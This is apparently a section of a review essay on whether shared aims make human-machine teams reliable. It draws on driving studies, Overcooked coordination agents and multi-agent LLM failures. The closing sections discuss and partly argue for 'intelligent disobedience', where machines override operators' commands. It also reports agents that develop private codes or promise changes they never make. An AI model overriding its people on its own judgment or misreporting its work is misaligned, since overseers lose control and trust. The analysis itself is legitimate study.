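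The drivers' written comments also give reason to doubt that agreement always helps. Some drivers felt less responsible in traded control when they and the car intended the same thing. One knew he could step in, but also that the car could finish the manoeuvre without him. These are a few comments from a small group of students and researchers, but if agreement makes drivers relax, it could weaken the supervision that a Level 2 car depends on.

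### Feeling safe in a Tesla

An earlier study used the experience of people who drive such cars on real roads. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched interviews with 99 users of a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving for passages about accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane. They judged whether the car had tracked the driver's reasons, which here meant doing what the driver expected, and whether the driver felt safe or trusted it. If we add up their counts for the four tasks, we get:

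| | Car did what the driver expected | Car did something else |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

No driver described feeling unsafe when the car had done what they expected. But drivers felt safe in 13 of the 50 passages where it had done something unexpected. Some thought the car drove better than they did, and others were confident they could take over. One kept a foot on the accelerator to override any sudden braking.

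Part of this pattern comes from the method, because the researchers judged both things from the same interview comments. A driver who complains that the car braked dangerously is unlikely to say that it did what he wanted. The interviews also contain no crash data, and Suryana and colleagues caution that perceived risk can differ a lot from the actual risk of a crash.

The contented drivers are at least as relevant to reliability as the frightened ones. One didn't want to be bothered with changing lanes and was sure that the car would do it properly. The researchers counted this as a success for tracking. Yet the driver of a Level 2 car has to check every lane change, and a driver with that attitude may be slow to notice a bad one.

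### Two cooks with one score

Researchers can control aims more easily in a game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both receive the same 20 points, so their aims within the game are identical.

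Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with a program that imitated human players. An experiment with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. An agent trained with even a crude imitation of a person did better in most of the game's kitchens.

Training an agent against copies of itself works well for Go, where an opponent's mistake only helps, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses a move that would earn 8 points if its partner responded perfectly. The partner doesn't, and they get 1 point, the worst result available. Agents that train together can also develop private codes. In the card game Hanabi, some learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a meaning no human partner would guess.

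*PopGen* (2026) describes what such agents do when their partner performs only part of the work. One partner served soup but never fetched an onion. The agent trained with copies of itself didn't fetch any either, so no soup got made. PopPlay, an agent trained with more varied partners, put about five onions in the pot per game. Another partner filled the pot but never started it. The agent trained with copies of itself then fetched a dish 22 times per game and never served anything. People can cause similar trouble by being untidy. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when players left plates on several counters, trained agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

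Newer methods do better. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained a population of agents in many randomly generated kitchens. They then trained another agent to cooperate with all of these agents and to predict what would happen next. When 73 people played with six kinds of agent, this agent had the highest average score, although it had never trained in the kitchens used for the test. Players also found it the most adaptable, and less frustrating than the others.

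*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) recorded how many times the person and agent bumped into each other per delivered dish in games with 40 people. This measure is closer to reliability than a score is, because a higher score isn't quite the same as fewer failures.

In all these experiments, the agents improved because they learned to cope with different partners. Their aims stayed the same, since all the players were already working for the same points. The experiments therefore show that sharing an aim isn't enough, but they don't show how much it contributes to reliability.

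Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, claim a large benefit from letting both sides adapt to each other. In their navigation task, the success rate rose from 70.3 to 85.5 per cent. But the "human" was a program, and the version without mutual adaptation also lacked an instructor and a module that matched the partners' internal representations, so any of the three could have caused the improvement.

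One Overcooked example does involve different aims. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person who dislikes onions tries to make tomato soup, which takes many extra moves, and an agent trained to maximise points spoils it. An agent that would only make onion soup would do well by the game's rules and badly by the person's, so whether it is reliable depends on who sets the requirement. Part of the claim that shared aims improve reliability is therefore true by definition, because a system can't reliably do what someone requires if it is working towards something else. The claim is more interesting for failures that everyone would recognise, such as a crash.

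### Teams of AI agents

Programmers now also give a single job to several agents based on language models. *ToMAS* (2026) summarises a study in which Cemri and colleagues examined 1,642 recorded runs from seven such systems. They identified 14 kinds of failure and traced most failures to poor specification and coordination rather than to weaknesses in the underlying model.

*ToMAS* defines one of their three categories, "inter-agent misalignment", as failing to track, interpret or respond correctly to other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) includes conflicting objectives in the category, along with breakdowns in communication and coordination. An agent that overlooks a teammate's message counts as misaligned even if both are trying to make the same program work. The share of failures in this category would therefore overstate how often the agents' aims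 differed.

*CooperBench* (2026) breaks down the causes in more detail for agents that write software together. Some agents never exchanged the information they needed for a joint decision. Some promised a change and didn't make it, while their partner carried on as if they had. Others heard their partner's plan and wrote code that ignored it. Letting the agents communicate didn't by itself improve their coordination. *AECP* (2026) proposes recording each agent's promises and checking its code against them, which is similar to what Tambe did for his helicopters.

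Agents that share an aim can also leave an important rule unsettled. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), researchers split an eight-step calculation among agents, with one step each. All ten runs failed over whether to round at every step or only at the end. Rounding 1.4 and 1.4 before adding them gives 2, but adding them first and then rounding gives 3. The agents discussed rounding in every run but never agreed, because the question lay between two agents' tasks and neither was in charge of it.

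We can't tell from these studies how many failures better alignment would prevent. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, and successful teams may make the same mistakes but recover from them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) makes claims about which failures occur, but not how often. A team may also be the wrong choice for many tasks, since *ToMAS* reports that a simpler system generally performs better when both have the same budget.

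### Do controllers who are alike fail together?

Even if agreement prevents conflicts, it could make another kind of failure more likely. Controllers that are alike may overlook the same problems, and then neither can correct the other.

Suppose that a driver and a car each miss 1 per cent of hazards, and that either can avoid a hazard alone. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 hazard in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose that a tenth of each one's misses have a common cause, such as low sun that blinds both the driver and the car's camera. This cause makes both miss 10 hazards in 10,000. Their other misses, 0.9 per cent each, coincide by chance on about 0.8 hazards in 10,000 (0.009 × 0.009). Altogether, both miss about 11 hazards in 10,000.

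If *p* is each controller's rate of misses and β is the share with a common cause, then approximately

both miss = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* at 1 per cent, this gives:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Hazards that both miss, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 50% | 50 |
| All | 100 |

So the rate of joint failure doubles if just one miss in a hundred has a common cause. Adding controllers doesn't help much. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes to make AI systems reliable by having several agents reach a consensus. If three agents each make an error 1 per cent of the time, a majority vote is wrong about 3 times in 10,000 when their errors are independent, but about 12 times when a tenth of the errors have a cause that affects all three. Adding more agents can't bring that below 10 in 10,000.

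This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to make controllers more alike. But we assumed that either controller could avoid the hazard alone, which isn't true when they steer against each other. The controller who missed the hazard can hold the car on course while the other tries to steer away. If one miss is enough to cause a crash, the system fails in 1 − 0.99² of cases, or 199 times in 10,000.

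The same two controllers, with the same independent errors, can therefore fail either once or 199 times in 10,000, depending on whether the one who has missed the hazard gives way. Watching the road independently helps only if the controllers agree on what to do when one of them sees something. They need to agree that avoiding the hazard comes first, even if their other aims differ.

A car that yields to either controller also reacts to false alarms from both. If each controller wrongly reports a hazard in 1 per cent of safe situations, the car will react needlessly in about 199 out of 10,000. This may be acceptable if the car only slows down, but less so if it swerves.

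Making the controllers more alike can prevent crashes caused by conflicts between them, but it can also lead them to miss the same hazards. If it gives a tenth of their misses a common cause, it adds about 10 joint misses per 10,000 hazards. To make the system safer overall, it must then prevent more than 10 crashes from conflicts over the same 10,000 hazards. We can't tell from the simulator study or the Tesla interviews how many joint misses it adds or how many crashes it prevents.

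### Can they share aims but not blind spots?

The obvious answer to the objection is for the person and the machine to share aims but not sensors, data or beliefs. A driver and a car can share the aim of avoiding a cyclist while the driver looks through the windscreen and the car uses radar, which still works when low sun dazzles the driver. SAFe-Copilot uses such a difference by treating the driver's steering as evidence of what she has seen.

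Shared aims can even make differences in belief more useful. If a driver is known to want to spare the cyclist and still steers towards him, the car can infer that she has probably seen something on the other side. If she might just prefer that lane, her steering is much weaker evidence that she has. Mirsky and colleagues argue that people and agents should investigate when they disagree about a fact and perhaps negotiate when their interests conflict. A majority vote would settle either kind of disagreement without identifying which kind it was.

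In practice, aims and beliefs are harder to separate. The agents in the first stage of Zhang and colleagues' training all pursued the same score but developed different habits, which supports the separation. When holding an onion below a pot, for example, some preferred to walk left and others to go for the pot. But in *PopGen*, agents trained by three different methods all specialised in putting soup in dishes and did little when their partner was already doing that job, even though two of the methods were designed to expose agents to varied partners. Similarly, in the tomato example, the common aim helped to produce a common weakness. Onion soup earns the most points for the effort, so agents that train for points learn to make only onion soup, and none learns to help someone who wants tomatoes.

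Something similar could happen if a manufacturer used the same recordings to teach its car what to look for and how to drive. If the recordings contain few cyclists at night, the car may fail to recognise them and also leave them too little room. A second program trained on the same recordings would make the same mistakes, so it wouldn't help catch them.

Relying on the car can also make the driver's errors less independent of the car's. We assumed that the driver misses 1 per cent of hazards whatever the car does, but if he relies on it to point out hazards, he will overlook many more of those it misses. If he misses 30 per cent of them, both fail 30 times in 10,000, even though his eyes and the car's radar have nothing in common. The contented Tesla drivers make this plausible, because a car that nearly always does what its driver wants gives him little reason to keep checking it. Shared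 control may counteract this by keeping his hands busy, which is how George and colleagues interpret their drivers' faster reactions.

### When should a machine refuse?

A blind person and a guide dog want to arrive safely but perceive the street very differently. If the person tells the dog to go forward and a car is coming, the dog refuses. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that machines should sometimes do the same, and describes five steps that she and the computer scientist Peter Stone worked out for a guide robot:

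1. It has a standing goal, such as keeping the person safe.
2. It works out what the person wants at the moment.
3. It infers how the person plans to get it.
4. It checks whether that plan is consistent with both goals.
5. If not, it asks, suggests another plan or, if necessary, overrides the command.

An ordinary emergency brake lacks the third step. If the person asks for a left turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing they can't manage, the robot can suggest another route straight away rather than having to refuse at the kerb.

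A guide dog may stand still or pull its handler around an obstacle. Mirsky places pulling at a higher level of autonomy because the dog briefly takes control. The distinction matters for cars because a machine that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong most of the time when it intervenes.

Suppose that 1 lane change in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a car detects 99 per cent of the dangerous ones but also raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of the safe ones. In 100,000 lane changes, it will correctly stop 99 and wrongly stop 999, so about 9 per cent of its interventions are justified. If the car intervenes by waiting a few seconds before changing lanes, ten needless delays are worth accepting to avoid one crash. If it intervenes by wrenching the wheel back halfway through, the ten needless interventions may cause more harm than the justified one prevents. The car should therefore need much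 stronger evidence of danger to take over the steering during a lane change than to delay starting one.

The car could also ask the driver first, but even an attentive driver needs two or three seconds to respond. Mirsky and colleagues point out that consulting a person achieves little if they lack the time, context or expertise to decide. If the car asks too often, its requests become a burden.

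Mirsky cites research on machines that can override their operators on land, under water and in the air, including a 2018 paper by Maurer and colleagues, *Designing a Guardian Angel*, on letting an automated car override its driver. She thinks navigation suits such machines because it has clear goals, well-defined rules and good sensor data. That is more true of an empty motorway than of a busy street. The overtaking experiment didn't test how well such a car would do, because the driver was meant to correct the machine in every planned failure. George and colleagues leave the opposite case to future research. In that case the machine would have better information than the driver, for example because it had detected a vehicle in the driver's blind spot.

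An override can have bad effects even when it is correct. Mirsky warns that people may trust a machine less if it acts against their intuition, whatever the outcome, and that overrides make it harder to say who is responsible. Someone could also exploit a machine's ability to disobey, for instance by tricking it into ignoring its own safeguards. She recommends starting with cases where the people and the machine have exactly the same objectives, setting clear limits on what the machine may do alone, and leaving its designers in ultimate control.

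### Does a refusal break a shared intention?

The person with the guide dog wants to get to the shops, and the command "forward" is one step on the way. On Bratman's account, the dog's refusal leaves that larger intention intact, because the dog rejects only a sub-plan that would have defeated the intention. The refusal needn't be wrong on Gilbert's account either, because she rules out abandoning a joint commitment alone, and the dog hasn't abandoned the trip.

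A refusal is harder to reconcile with a joint commitment if it ends the whole activity. Suppose a driver asks her car to overtake a lorry, but the car judges the gap in oncoming traffic too short and stays behind. Under the definition by Levesque and colleagues, a partner may drop a joint goal once it believes that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. Overtaking in a short gap is dangerous but not impossible, so a car that refuses seems to break its commitment.

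Engineers can avoid this by making safety a condition of the goal from the start, so that the driver and the car are committed to overtaking only while the gap is long enough. If the car then detects that the gap is too short, giving up serves the shared goal, as long as the car tells the driver. If it doesn't, she may think it missed her request and start to steer out herself.

But this works only if the driver accepts the condition. Mirsky suggests that an automated car might break a speed limit when its passenger has a medical emergency. The car would then be cooperating with the passenger while disobeying the people who set the limit. The reverse happens when a driver wants to frighten a cyclist and her car moves away from him. The car does not share her intention, and we can't defend its action as a better way of getting what she wanted.

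The car should still move away, because the cyclist's claim to safety doesn't depend on the driver's aims. The manufacturer should also tell the driver before she buys the car that it will sometimes put someone else's interests ahead of hers.
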